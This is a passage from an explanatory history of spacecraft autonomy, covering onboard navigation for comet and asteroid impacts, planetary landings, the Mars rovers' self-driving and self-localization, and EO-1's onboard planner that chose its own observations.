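This technique, visual odometry, measures a vehicle's motion by tracking features between successive pictures. It shows how far the vehicle has moved but cannot locate it on a map.

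### Hitting a comet and an asteroid

Far from any planet, a spacecraft can find its position by photographing nearby asteroids against the stars. A close asteroid appears to shift against the stars as the spacecraft moves, and sightings of several asteroids fix the spacecraft's position. Deep Space 1's AutoNav, which supplied Remote Agent's asteroid lists, did this onboard. It is unrelated to the driving software of the same name on later Mars rovers.

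Deep Space 1's AutoNav could also follow a target during a flyby. In July 1999 the spacecraft passed about 26 km from the asteroid Braille, but the asteroid looked much fainter to the camera than expected, so the software could not lock on to it and the camera missed the close views. Two years later the spacecraft tracked the nucleus of comet Borrelly and photographed it in detail.

NASA's Deep Impact mission adapted this software to steer a probe into comet Tempel 1. The spacecraft released the probe into the comet's path on 3 July 2005, and the mission's AutoNav took control two hours before impact. AutoNav used pictures taken every 15 seconds to update its estimate of the probe's path, which it corrected 90, 35 and 12.5 minutes before impact. The comet was about 133 million km from Earth, so a signal took almost 15 minutes for the round trip. Controllers therefore could not have used a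 picture taken shortly before the last correction to adjust that correction.

The software also had to choose where to hit. From far away it could aim at the centre of the comet's light, but on an irregular body that point might lie near a shadow. As the probe got closer, the software looked for a sunlit area that the main spacecraft could also see from a safe distance. The probe hit such an area at about 10 km per second.

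NASA's second DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, faced a similar problem in September 2022. Its target, Dimorphos, was about 160 metres across and orbited a larger asteroid, Didymos. Four hours before impact, when the navigation software took control, Dimorphos was not yet visible as a separate object in the camera's images. The software steered by Didymos first and switched to Dimorphos within the last hour. It had to tell the two apart by size and brightness, with no earlier close-up images of either.

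Signals took only about 38 seconds each way, but the spacecraft was travelling at 6.1 km per second and would cover more than 460 km during a signal's round trip. It hit Dimorphos about 25 metres from the centre and shortened the asteroid's orbit around Didymos by about 33 minutes.

The 2005 craft needed a good estimate of distance to avoid hitting its target, but the 2022 craft was supposed to collide, so direction mattered far more than distance. Its success is good evidence that software can find and track a small target, but little evidence about whether software could hold a spacecraft safely beside one.

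### Choosing safe ground

Neither Viking lander could detect boulders. China's Chang'e 3, which landed on the Moon on 14 December 2013, checked for hazards in two stages. As it descended from about 2.4 km, software searched camera pictures for large craters and rocks and steered the lander away from them. At about 100 metres, the lander hovered while a laser scanner measured the shape of the ground. The software picked a smooth, level patch within reach, and the lander moved sideways to land there.

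Hovering uses fuel, and a laser scan shows only a small area, but the method works without a detailed map. NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu, depended on a map instead. The team had planned for a safe area about 50 metres across and expected to guide the spacecraft with a laser that measured distance. After OSIRIS-REx arrived in 2018, they found boulders almost everywhere. The site they chose, Nightingale, had a usable area only about 16 metres across.

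They switched to their backup method, which used a camera. People used months of pictures to build a catalogue of features on Bennu, such as rocks and small craters. During the descent, the software calculated how each feature should look from the spacecraft's estimated position in the current sunlight, then searched for that view in the new pictures. Differences between the features' expected and actual positions in the pictures showed the error in the estimate.

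The team also stored a map of dangerous ground on the spacecraft. When the spacecraft was about five metres up, its software would check the predicted point of contact against this map and back away if the point lay in a marked area. On 20 October 2020, with a signal delay of about 18.5 minutes each way, the software classed the predicted point as safe, and OSIRIS-REx touched down within a metre of its target. People on Earth had assessed each rock months before, so the software only had to calculate which part of the map the spacecraft was about to touch. A mistaken wave-off would have wasted an attempt but probably would not have destroyed the spacecraft.

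### Perseverance finds itself on a map

A spacecraft falling towards Mars cannot back away. For Perseverance's landing in February 2021, JPL therefore combined terrain-relative navigation, which finds the spacecraft's position by matching camera images to a stored map, with a choice among safe places to land. Terrain-relative navigation let the team accept Jezero crater despite its cliffs, sand dunes and boulder fields. Swati Mohan, who led the guidance work for the landing, estimated the chance of a safe landing there at about 85% without the technique and 99% with it.

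Perseverance got its last reliable position fix before entering the atmosphere, and winds during the descent could move it unpredictably. By the time it had dropped its heat shield and was descending by parachute, its estimated position could be wrong by as much as 3.2 km. JPL required the new system to reduce that error to 40 metres within about ten seconds.

The system worked in these steps:

1. At a height of about 4 km, a camera began photographing the ground. The software used the estimated height and orientation to stretch and rotate each picture so that it matched the scale and direction of the map, which engineers had made from orbital images.
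2. It took a few large patches from the map and searched for them across a wide area of the first pictures. Large patches are less likely to match the wrong place, so this stage could remove an error of kilometres.
3. It then searched for many smaller patches, each close to where the improved estimate predicted it. The smaller patches gave a more precise position, and the software rejected any match that was inconsistent with the others.
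4. It combined the matches with readings from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, which tracked the rover's motion between pictures.
5. Just before the rover dropped away from its parachute, the software looked at a second stored map, which graded the ground by danger. It selected the safest place that the rover could reach with its fuel, and the engines steered there.

People and programs on Earth had made the second map by counting rocks and measuring slopes in the sharpest orbital pictures. The camera located the rover on that map but did not search for rocks. A boulder too small to appear in the orbital pictures would still have been a danger, although the team could estimate from the surrounding ground how common such boulders were.

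Perseverance landed about five metres from the point its software had selected. That distance includes both navigation and steering errors, which suggests that the position estimate was much more accurate than the required 40 metres. However, this was a single landing, on a clear day in good light, at a site whose cliffs and rocks gave the software many features to match.

The method also addresses part of what went wrong with Hakuto-R. Matching camera images to a map can correct an estimate that has drifted by kilometres, and when dozens of matches agree, the software is unlikely to reject them as a sensor fault. But the method works only if the map is accurate and the camera captures enough detail.

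### Ingenuity over the sand

The small helicopter Ingenuity travelled to Mars with Perseverance. NASA had planned up to five test flights, but Ingenuity made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024. It carried no map to match against, so it used visual odometry, tracking features on the ground with a downward camera about 30 times a second and combining the results with readings from a laser altimeter and motion sensors. On its last flight, the ground did not have enough visible detail for it to track.

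A fault on Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, showed how closely the helicopter depended on its camera. One picture went missing, and every later picture carried the wrong time. The software therefore compared each picture with the position expected at a different moment and tried to correct errors that did not exist, which made Ingenuity swing back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It landed safely partly because its designers had programmed the software to ignore the camera in the last part of a descent, to avoid problems from blowing dust.

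By January 2024 Ingenuity had reached an area of smooth sand ripples with few rocks. It cut its 71st flight short there because the camera could not find enough surface features to track. On 18 January controllers sent it straight up to 12 metres and down again to find out where it was. About 20 seconds after takeoff, the software again had too few features to track.

JPL and AeroVironment, which had helped build the helicopter, later concluded that poor velocity estimates had most likely let Ingenuity drift sideways as it came down. It hit the slope of a sand ripple hard and tipped suddenly, and the strain snapped its fast-spinning blades. Pictures taken afterwards showed the broken blades, but nobody saw the landing and the radio link had dropped out, so investigators had to reconstruct the sequence from limited data. Ingenuity's designers had built it for test flights over ground with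 plenty of small rocks, and its dozens of successful flights there were weaker evidence of how it would perform over smooth sand.

### Back to the Moon

Private companies tried to land on the Moon three times in the first half of 2025. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed successfully on 2 March on a fairly smooth plain in Mare Crisium. It matched camera pictures to find its position, moved away from hazards twice during the final descent, and touched down upright within 100 metres of its target.

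Four days later, Intuitive Machines' Athena came down near the south pole and ended up on its side in a crater, about 250 metres from its intended site. The company blamed noisy readings from the lander's laser altimeter and problems with its crater-matching cameras. The Sun stays low near the pole, so shadows are long and craters look different from how they appear in orbital pictures taken at another time. Athena sent only limited data before its batteries ran down.

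In June, ispace tried again with a lander called Resilience. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor. According to ispace, the laser rangefinder began to give valid readings later than planned, and the lander had not slowed enough by then to land safely. In the company's 2023 attempt, by contrast, the software had rejected a correct height while there was still time to use it.

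## How Mars rovers came to drive themselves, 1997 to 2026

Unlike a lander during descent, a rover can stop at almost any time and wait for instructions, so mission teams could plan most drives on Earth and send them as command sequences. Every NASA rover since 1997 has also carried some software for avoiding hazards, known on the later rovers as AutoNav. According to Universe Today, Spirit and Opportunity used it for about 5% of their distance and Perseverance for about 90%.

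### From laser stripes to stereo maps

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) compares the four generations of rover. A step here is one round of taking pictures, choosing a path and driving a short way along it.

| | Sojourner | Spirit and Opportunity | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landed | 1997 | 2004 | 2012 | 2021 |
| Processor speed | 2 MHz | 20 MHz | 133 MHz | two at 133 MHz, plus an image-processing chip |
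| Terrain points per step | 20 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 40,000 to 200,000 | 240,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Pause per step | unknown | about 2 minutes | about 2 minutes | usually none |
| Longest distance in 31 sols | 69 m | 1,906 m (Opportunity) | 1,553 m | 5,063 m |

Sojourner, the small rover that landed with Mars Pathfinder, had a processor too slow to compare whole pictures, so it projected laser stripes onto the ground ahead and photographed them. A rock or a hole shifted a stripe from where it would have fallen on flat ground, and the size of the shift gave the height at that point. With 20 of these heights, the software could detect a large rock or a drop and turn the rover away. Sojourner had to stop every 50 cm to work out its next move, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Sets a New Land Speed Record on Mars*. It drove about 104 metres in all and stayed close to its lander.

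Spirit and Opportunity used pairs of cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the left and right pictures than a distant hill does, so the rovers' software could calculate distances from the shifts. It turned these distances into a grid of the ground ahead, graded each rover-sized patch for steps, slope and roughness, and laid a set of curved paths over the grid. It scored each path on the safety of the ground it crossed and how well it led towards the goal. The rover drove a short distance along the best path, then stopped and repeated the process.

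Because the software graded whole rover-sized patches, it would avoid a rock that could have passed safely between the wheels. This method was also slow. At 4.2 cm per second, Perseverance's top speed, a rover covers a metre in 24 seconds. Pausing for two minutes after every metre would make the drive take six times as long. Rankin and colleagues say that autonomous driving made the earlier rovers four to ten times slower.

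Spirit and Opportunity also carried software for visual odometry, which Spirit's lander had used to measure its sideways drift. A rover can estimate how far it has gone by counting wheel turns, but the estimate is wrong when the wheels slip. Visual odometry measures how far the rover has actually moved. Each measurement took minutes on a 20 MHz processor, so the team often left it off where the ground looked easy.

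### Stuck in the sand

On 20 March 2005, while crossing a plain of low sand ripples, Opportunity drove 219 metres, a single-sol distance record that stood until Perseverance. On 26 April it was following a 90-metre route planned on Earth, without visual odometry, when its wheels sank into a ripple. The wheels kept turning for roughly the last 50 metres of the planned drive, but the rover hardly moved. The software counted the wheel turns as progress, and the body stayed too level to trigger a tilt limit.

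Opportunity was stuck in a ripple that the team called Purgatory. To find out how to free it, engineers at JPL buried a test rover in a mixture of sand and powder similar to the ripple's. Opportunity backed out on 4 June, after more than five weeks.

Afterwards the planners added slip checks to drives over sand. Slip is the share of wheel motion that produces no movement, so a rover that advances one metre while its wheels turn through ten has a slip of 90%. Every few metres, the rover used visual odometry to measure its progress and ended the drive if the slip was too high. These checks took much less time than continuous visual odometry. The planners also began to route Opportunity around the larger ripples.

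In April 2009 Spirit broke through a thin crust into loose sand at a place the team named Troy. Its right front wheel had stopped working three years earlier, and it had been driving backwards, dragging the wheel. Months of tests on Earth and attempts on Mars did not free the rover, and a second wheel failed. In January 2010 NASA announced that Spirit would stay where it was. The rover could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter Sun, and it sent its last signal that March.

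A slip check would have stopped Opportunity much sooner, but it offers less protection at a place like Troy, because it detects soft ground only after the wheels are in it. Better obstacle detection would not have helped either rover, because both got stuck in ground with an ordinary shape, and AutoNav could measure only shape. Rankin and colleagues say that Perseverance still has this limitation, so people have to mark possible sand traps for it.

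### Planning while moving

Curiosity used the same approach with a processor more than six times as fast. Its designers used much of the extra speed to take four pairs of pictures at each step and process four times as many points, and the pause remained about two minutes. By April 2022, after nearly ten years on Mars, Curiosity had driven only 1,117 metres with AutoNav.

Perseverance has a second processor of the same type for vision. This processor has a chip with circuits that engineers configured to match stereo pictures and run visual odometry. A typical scan gives about 600,000 measurements, according to Fakti.bg's *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for distance traveled on another planet*. The driving software, ENav, detects hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to Landymore's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* (2025).

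ENav considers about 1,700 possible paths, usually within six metres of the rover, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). It ranks them by quick estimates such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slower test, approximate clearance estimation, on a handful of the best. This test calculates the highest and lowest positions in which each wheel could come to rest, then uses them to find the worst tilt and the smallest gap under the rover's body. The software rejects any path whose worst case violates a limit. Perseverance can therefore drive over a rock that fits between its wheels. The team sent the rover straight into a dense boulder field that would have taken weeks to go around.

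The rover also takes pictures and plans its next movement while still finishing the last one. Its top speed now depends on the gears in its wheels, which designers chose for climbing.

The team used these abilities most heavily in March and April 2022, when it wanted to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 km away along the rover's route. Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than in its first 13 months, and its software planned 94.8% of that distance. Eleven of the 24 drives were longer than Opportunity's old record. The mission also sped up the journey by cutting back its science, shortening the planning day on Earth and sending plans that covered several sols. People chose the route, and they took the rover around a field of sand ripples because the shorter way through it carried a higher risk of faults.

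Driving for several sols without contact also made heading errors a problem. The rover needs an accurate heading to point its antenna at Earth, but its gyroscopes drift as it drives. Planners had usually scheduled when the rover would photograph the Sun and recalculate its heading. For the 2022 drives, they let the rover detect when the possible error had grown too large and make the correction itself.

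People on Earth never see most of the images the rover uses to make its driving decisions. A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of images, well over half of what all the relay orbiters together carried on an average day in spring 2026. The team usually retrieves every fifth pair of images, plus the last few pairs from each drive and any that show something odd. After the rover has moved on, the team can use these to reconstruct much of what happened.

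### What the 90% figure means

Perseverance is often reported to have driven itself for 90% of its journey. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, also says that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, but gives a more complicated breakdown. Up to 11 December 2025, the rover was free to choose a path around obstacles for 75% of its distance. For 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth and ignored whatever its image processing found. For less than 1%, it would stop for an obstacle but not go around it.

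A paper on ENav, quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*, says that about 90% of the driving used ENav "to evaluate the terrain". That wording probably explains why the figure is higher than three-quarters, since on some drives along a fixed path the software mapped the ground but could not change the route. Three-quarters is therefore the better figure for the share of its driving that Perseverance has steered itself, and it is still many times the share for any earlier NASA rover.

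A percentage is also a poor measure of how much a rover can do alone. By a count that Rankin and colleagues cite, China's Zhurong, which landed in May 2021, drove itself for more than 40% of roughly its first kilometre. But its longest autonomous drive in a sol over that period was about 15 metres.

### Why the share grew

Speed accounts for most of the change. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity could follow a route sent from Earth, over ground planners had already seen, several times faster than they could drive with AutoNav. Planners therefore saved AutoNav for the end of a drive, to gain some tens of metres beyond the ground visible in their pictures. Perseverance is no longer slower when it drives itself. Maimone and colleagues give an average of 93 metres an hour when the rover chooses its path and 82 when it follows a path from Earth. The two averages are not directly comparable, since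 planners may well keep control on harder ground, but they show that planners no longer lose time by letting the rover choose.

Energy also mattered because Spirit and Opportunity ran on solar power, and driving slowly kept their computers and cameras on for longer. Perseverance has a plutonium power source, so Universe Today calls the comparison with Opportunity unfair. But Curiosity also runs on plutonium and hardly used AutoNav, so power alone cannot explain the difference.

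Sharp rocks also punctured Curiosity's wheels. Rankin and colleagues list this damage, along with the mission's sampling priorities, among the reasons the rover used AutoNav so little. The software looked for rocks too big to climb, so it did not protect the wheels from small, pointed ones. Perseverance has sturdier wheels and a mission that requires long drives between sampling sites.

The effect of trust is harder to separate from the other causes, because the evidence comes from what teams did, and they had several reasons for doing it. The share of driving done autonomously stayed low for 17 years, then jumped within about a year of the new hardware's arrival, at the same laboratory. Perseverance drove more than four times as far with AutoNav in one month as Curiosity had in almost ten years. If general distrust had been the main obstacle, the share would probably have risen gradually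 as teams gained experience. Trust probably mattered more for the length of the drives, because a team that lets a rover drive for three sols without review has to believe that it will stop when it should.

### How a safe corridor closes

Small errors in visual odometry add up over a drive. After each drive, specialists on Earth have traditionally matched the rover's pictures to a map made from orbit and sent back a corrected position. *Lunar Rover Localization Using Craters as Landmarks* (Matthies, Daftry and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard practice for planetary rovers. This practice hardly restricted rovers that drove themselves for a few tens of metres, but it does restrict Perseverance, which drives itself farther.

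Before a long drive, planners mark the orbital map with keep-in zones, where AutoNav may look for a path, and keep-out zones around dangers such as sand. The rover can respect these only if it knows where it is on that map. On earlier missions, planners estimated the likely error by hand and enlarged each keep-out zone to allow for it. Perseverance does this onboard. Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, give the rule. The software adds 5% of the distance driven when visual odometry works and 50% when it fails:

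r = 0.05 × (distance measured by visual odometry) + 0.5 × (distance without it)

The rover could be anywhere within a circle of radius r around its estimated position, so the software expands every keep-out zone by r and shrinks every keep-in zone by the same amount. A corridor between two keep-out zones therefore narrows by 2r. After a drive of 655.8 metres over sols 717 to 719, r had reached 32.92 metres, about 5% of the distance driven.

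On sol 383, in March 2022, Perseverance began a three-sol drive north between areas of deep sand. Planners had drawn keep-out zones around the sand because AutoNav could not recognise it, and the rover enlarged these zones to allow for the uncertainty in its position. By sol 385 that uncertainty had reached 26.91 metres, enough to close any gap narrower than about 54 metres. The rover drove 14 metres that sol and then stopped with a fault because it had no permitted path. The stop was correct under the rules, since the rover could not judge for itself whether the corridor was free of sand. *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) uses this drive to show why the rover needed a way to correct its own position.

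Such a stop delays the rover even though nothing is wrong with it. According to NASA, people can take a day or more to work out the rover's position and send it back. Planners also simulate each drive beforehand, and if a passage looks likely to close, they may shorten the drive and use the remaining time for science.

### Matching the ground to a map

With the solution, Global Localization, the rover does the matching itself. During landing, Perseverance compared pictures taken from above with a map that also showed the ground from above. On the ground, its cameras photograph the fronts of rocks from about two metres up, so the software first has to work out what the scene would look like from overhead.

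1. The rover photographs the Sun to fix its heading, which leaves only its position to find.
2. It takes a panorama, usually five pairs of pictures, and the software evens out their brightness.
3. The software calculates distances from each pair and uses them to lay the pictures flat, as an overhead view with one pixel for every 25 cm of ground.
4. It slides this view across the stored map and scores the match at each position. A search out to 30 metres in each direction covers 240 by 240 positions.
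5. It takes the best match as the rover's position, then estimates the position more finely by comparing the scores around it.

The scoring made the method reliable. The rover and the orbiter have different cameras and photograph the ground under different light, so brightness alone is a poor basis for matching their images. The software instead records whether each pixel's eight neighbours are brighter or darker than that pixel. A change in lighting can alter every brightness value and leave most of this pattern intact. The software also ignores pixels hidden behind rocks, because they would otherwise count against a correct match.

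Nash and colleagues tested the method on 264 panoramas from Perseverance's first two and a half years. Its positions differed from those of human specialists by 0.36 metres on average and 1.07 metres at most. Two common alternatives were wrong by more than 5 metres in over 80% of cases. The specialists' positions are accurate only to about half a metre, so the 0.36-metre average measures agreement with them more than true accuracy. That distinction hardly matters for steering around a sand trap. It matters more that the method made no large errors, because a false position reported with high confidence could send a rover into a keep-out zone.

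### A fast processor with weak memory

The calculation would have taken far too long on the rover's radiation-resistant main computer, which is decades behind ordinary computers in speed. Perseverance also carried a base station for communicating with the helicopter Ingenuity, and the station had a commercial phone processor, the Snapdragon 801. In one test on Mars, this processor ran the whole calculation in 32 seconds. Sending it the pictures over a slow cable took about half an hour, but the rover could do other work meanwhile.

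The processor has no protection against radiation, which can flip a bit in its memory from 0 to 1 or back. Verma and colleagues expected about ten such errors in a day of continuous use. Their design ran the calculation twice, restarted the processor in between to clear its memory, and accepted the answer only if both runs agreed. Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, would detect changes to a picture or map. The main computer made the final checks, including one that limited how far a correction could move the rover's estimated position.

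Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe their trials of this method on Mars in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*. In the first full trial, in December 2024, the rover was to calculate its position without using the result. The trial failed when a picture arrived at the base station with the wrong checksum. In January 2025 both runs finished, but their answers differed by a millimetre, and the software rejected them as it was supposed to.

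Further runs also gave conflicting results, which suggested lasting damage to the memory. The memory stores a 1 as a small electric charge and renews it many times a second. In some cells the charge was leaking too quickly, so a 1 turned into a 0. Engineers wrote a program to find these weak cells by filling the memory with patterns and reading them back. By the end of 2025 they had found at least 46, according to Maimone and colleagues. A second program then occupied those parts of the memory so that the position software could not use them.

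New weak memory cells kept appearing, so the team also relaxed the test. Two answers now count as matching if they agree to within 10 cm. This was reasonable because most of the memory holds pictures, and one wrong pixel among many thousands barely affects the result. But agreement between two runs protects only against random errors. A mistake in the map or the program would affect both runs equally, and only the other checks could catch it.

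On 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres, the rover used its own calculation of its position for the first time. The first attempt failed on a checksum, and the next two gave identical results. The software moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the radius of uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. It succeeded again on 16 February, correcting the position by 0.35 metres after a 36-metre drive.

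On both drives, the rover's actual error was about 1% of the distance, far below the 5% that the rule assumes. This suggests that on many drives the keep-out zones grow much more than necessary, but two short drives are not enough evidence to loosen a rule that also has to cover bad cases.

*Censible* says the method allows "potentially unlimited" drives without a position sent from Earth, but the rover still needs a map. The team sent one covering about a square kilometre for the February tests, and people must choose, prepare and transmit each new one. When Nash and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, the longest drive without human review was still the 699.9 metres covered over three sols in April 2022.

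### 45.22 kilometres, and the limits people set

By 11 October 2026, its 2,006th sol, Perseverance had driven 45.22 km, more than the 45.16 km Opportunity covered in almost 15 years. Two months earlier, it had been about 200 metres short of Opportunity's total, a distance it could easily have covered in one AutoNav drive. Verma (2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, explains that the team stayed to study interesting rocks the rover had reached.

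The exact date of the record depends on how distance is counted. Maimone and colleagues credited Perseverance with 42.3 km of commanded driving by December 2025, while JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover passed 42.195 km only in June 2026. These counts differ by much more than the 60 metres by which Perseverance beat Opportunity.

The rover chooses its path within limits that people set. After thousands of simulations, the team raised the maximum tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the body to 20 cm. People also choose the destination and waypoints, although the team is exploring generative AI to propose such routes. People draw keep-out zones around sand, sample tubes and anything scientists want to leave undisturbed.

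Slip limits have also become more flexible. In September and October 2024, Perseverance climbed a slope of 15 to 20 degrees on its way out of Jezero crater. The wheels had very little grip, and drive after drive ended in a fault. Planners had expected an easy climb because the ground resembled places where rovers had driven well. The team drove the rover backwards and across the slope towards firmer ground. They also gave AutoNav tables of expected slip so the rover could keep driving when slip exceeded 50%. At another site, where slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, the scientists gave up and sent the rover elsewhere.

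Smooth ground caused a different problem, as it had for Ingenuity. Perseverance uses visual odometry for over 99% of its driving, and the measurement succeeds 99.83% of the time. But 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025, occurred on one smooth 75-metre stretch near the crater rim. They ended two drives early. For the next drive, on sol 1347, planners switched off the usual response to failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover is designed to free itself even after turning its wheels that far without moving forward, and the ground there was firm. After 26 metres the rover reached rockier terrain and the measurements recovered.

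With this decision, people took back some control over when the rover stopped, because they had information about the ground that its software lacked. The Opportunity team had taken a much greater risk in 2005 by sending that rover 90 metres across sand with no slip check.

Glare from a low Sun also limits how late the rover can drive. It spoils the navigation pictures, so the team parks the rover by mid-afternoon if the route leads towards the Sun. Maimone told Universe Today that enabling the rover to navigate despite the glare was the next challenge.

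### A faster rover in the desert

Perseverance's longest drive in one sol, 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, took about 4 hours 24 minutes. At that pace, a rover would need many years to cover the 1,800 km that Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would drive in four. JPL is testing a faster prototype called ERNEST, a four-wheeled rover 1.2 metres long. In March 2026 it drove about 26 km through the Colorado Desert in California, in 37 hours of driving over seven days, according to JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026). Some runs took place at dawn, dusk or night to imitate the long shadows near the Moon's poles.

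ERNEST reached 1 km/h. JPL calls this an order of magnitude faster than the top speed of the current Mars rovers, but it is closer to seven times the top speed Rankin and colleagues give for Perseverance. Engineers followed the rover and intervened occasionally, so the test showed only that the software could handle long distances with people nearby to help.

ERNEST can also lift its wheels and shift its weight to climb over obstacles. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, over thousands of hours of simulated driving. JPL reports that it then crossed sand ripples, rubble and steps on its own at an outdoor course in Pasadena. JPL describes this training in connection with the obstacle course, not the desert drives. The team has only begun to combine the two abilities so that the rover can decide whether to climb over an obstacle or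 go around it.

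## Software that chooses what to observe, 2003 to 2026

AutoNav chooses a rover's route to a place that people have picked, while other programs choose what a spacecraft should photograph or measure, which requires some judgement about what scientists will find useful. Engineers first put such software into routine use on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite that NASA launched in November 2000 to test new cameras. From 2003, JPL and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center equipped it with the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a set of programs that searched the satellite's pictures for eruptions, floods and ice and changed its schedule in response.

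EO-1's delays came from the way people worked rather than from signal travel time, which was negligible at its altitude of 705 km. Operators chose the satellite's targets at a weekly meeting, and ground stations often shipped its data on tape, which could take several days. By the time a scientist noticed an eruption and asked for another picture, the most interesting part might be over.

### From a picture to a new plan

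The software analysed pictures from Hyperion, an instrument that measured light in 220 bands, each pixel covering 30 metres of ground. It had about half the time of a 12 MHz processor, so it could use only 12 of those bands at once, as Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, explain. Most of the detectors were simple tests that scientists had written by hand, although the team later tried trained classifiers too. To find lava, the software compared the brightness at four infrared wavelengths, because hot rock usually gives off more light towards the longer ones. To follow the freezing of a lake in Minnesota, it sorted pixels into ice and water and calculated a ratio:

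ice fraction = ice pixels / (ice pixels + water pixels)

When a detector found something, the software sent a request to CASPER, the onboard planner. CASPER kept a plan running continuously and repaired it whenever something changed, whereas Remote Agent's planner had built each plan in one go. For example, a new picture of a volcano might overlap with another observation, and together they might need more power than the satellite had. To resolve this conflict, CASPER could move or delete one of the observations. It then checked the plan again and dealt with the next conflict, until none remained. This method is called iterative repair.

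A week's work included about 100 observations, which broke down into some 7,800 activities. Planning them all in detail would have taken 224 MB of memory, but CASPER had only 32 MB, so it kept most of the week as an outline and filled in the details about six hours ahead.

As in Remote Agent, an executive carried out the plan. It checked each command before sending it. Chien and colleagues describe how four layers guarded against the same two mistakes:

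| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on Earth | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Schedules "on" and "off" as a pair | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off at the time limit | Blocks any turn while the covers are open |
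| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode |

The layers were not fully independent. The team automatically generated checks in the executive from CASPER's model of the satellite, so a mistake in that model could have affected both programs. But the satellite's fault protection was separate, and the new software ran on the processor that managed the data recorder rather than on the main computer.

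### Mount Erebus, May 2004

*Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Davies, Chien and colleagues, describes what happened when EO-1 photographed the lava lake at the summit of Mount Erebus, Antarctica, in May 2004. The software found hot pixels in the picture and requested another. CASPER scheduled one for the next opportunity, dropping a routine observation of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy, to make room. Meanwhile, the satellite sent down a thumbnail and a count of the hot pixels with its ordinary telemetry, so scientists knew of the detection within two hours of the first picture. EO-1 took the second picture seven hours after the first, and it also showed heat.

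The team had picked Erebus because its heat was steady, so the test showed that the whole chain worked but revealed no new eruption. The volcano's polar location also helped, because EO-1's orbit passed near the poles and let it view sites there more often. It could view other sites at most about ten times in 16 days.

The software on EO-1 was new in that it acted on scientific data, as Steve Chien, who led the experiment, and his colleagues wrote in their paper. Chien made a broader claim in JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* (2004), calling it the first autonomy to let a spacecraft make decisions without waiting for commands from scientists, but Remote Agent had made many decisions without such commands in 1999.

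### Twelve years of routine work

The team extended the software's authority in steps. In March 2003 it only detected clouds. By October it could take a calibration picture and send it to Earth, and in early 2004 it began taking scientific pictures. The team first let it order its own follow-up pictures in April 2004. Each version first had to pass about 100 tests of the whole system on workstations, then more on computers more like the satellite's own, which took weeks or months.

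The team declared the software validated in May 2004 after 20 experiments, which consisted of four activities, such as taking a picture and then retargeting, repeated five times each (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006, *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*). The team had expected to fly it until at least spring 2005, but it became the satellite's main planning system. By 2007 it had carried out more than 11,000 further observations (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007, *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft*). By the time EO-1 retired in 2017, it had taken over 67,000 images and issued about 3 million commands (NASA, *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*). Together with a planner on the ground, the software controlled everything except changes of orbit.

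For most of these pictures, the software was fitting in requests from elsewhere. By 2007 it had ordered just over 1,500 follow-ups after analysing its own data. Other requests came automatically from satellites that covered the whole Earth in less detail. If one of them detected a hot spot at a volcano on EO-1's list, EO-1 would photograph it on a later pass. Scientists could set the conditions for each volcano. Kilauea in Hawaii erupts so often that a scientist might require several high-confidence alerts before EO-1 photographed it, whereas one low-confidence alert might be enough for a quieter volcano.

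According to NASA, more than 35% of the pictures triggered in this way showed heat, over 100 times the rate for routine monitoring. When a fissure opened at Erta Ale in Ethiopia in January 2017, volcanologists asked for pictures from EO-1, but an alert from another satellite had already triggered them, according to SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*.

### What it saved

The software reduced the cost of running EO-1, but sources give different figures for the saving. Sherwood and colleagues put it at $1 million a year. In the Space.com article *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, Chien says that annual costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. NASA Earth Observatory's *NASA’s On-orbit Test Bed* reports that the cost per image fell from about $7,500 to less than $600. An engineer had previously needed 67 steps to request an image, but with the software sent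 a single command with a goal.

Some of this was due to planning on the ground rather than decisions made in orbit. ASPEN, a version of CASPER that ran on the ground, took over much of the weekly work of choosing targets and scheduling turns and downloads. A better model of Hyperion's temperature in ASPEN also let the satellite take images at a rate one third higher, which lowered the cost per image.

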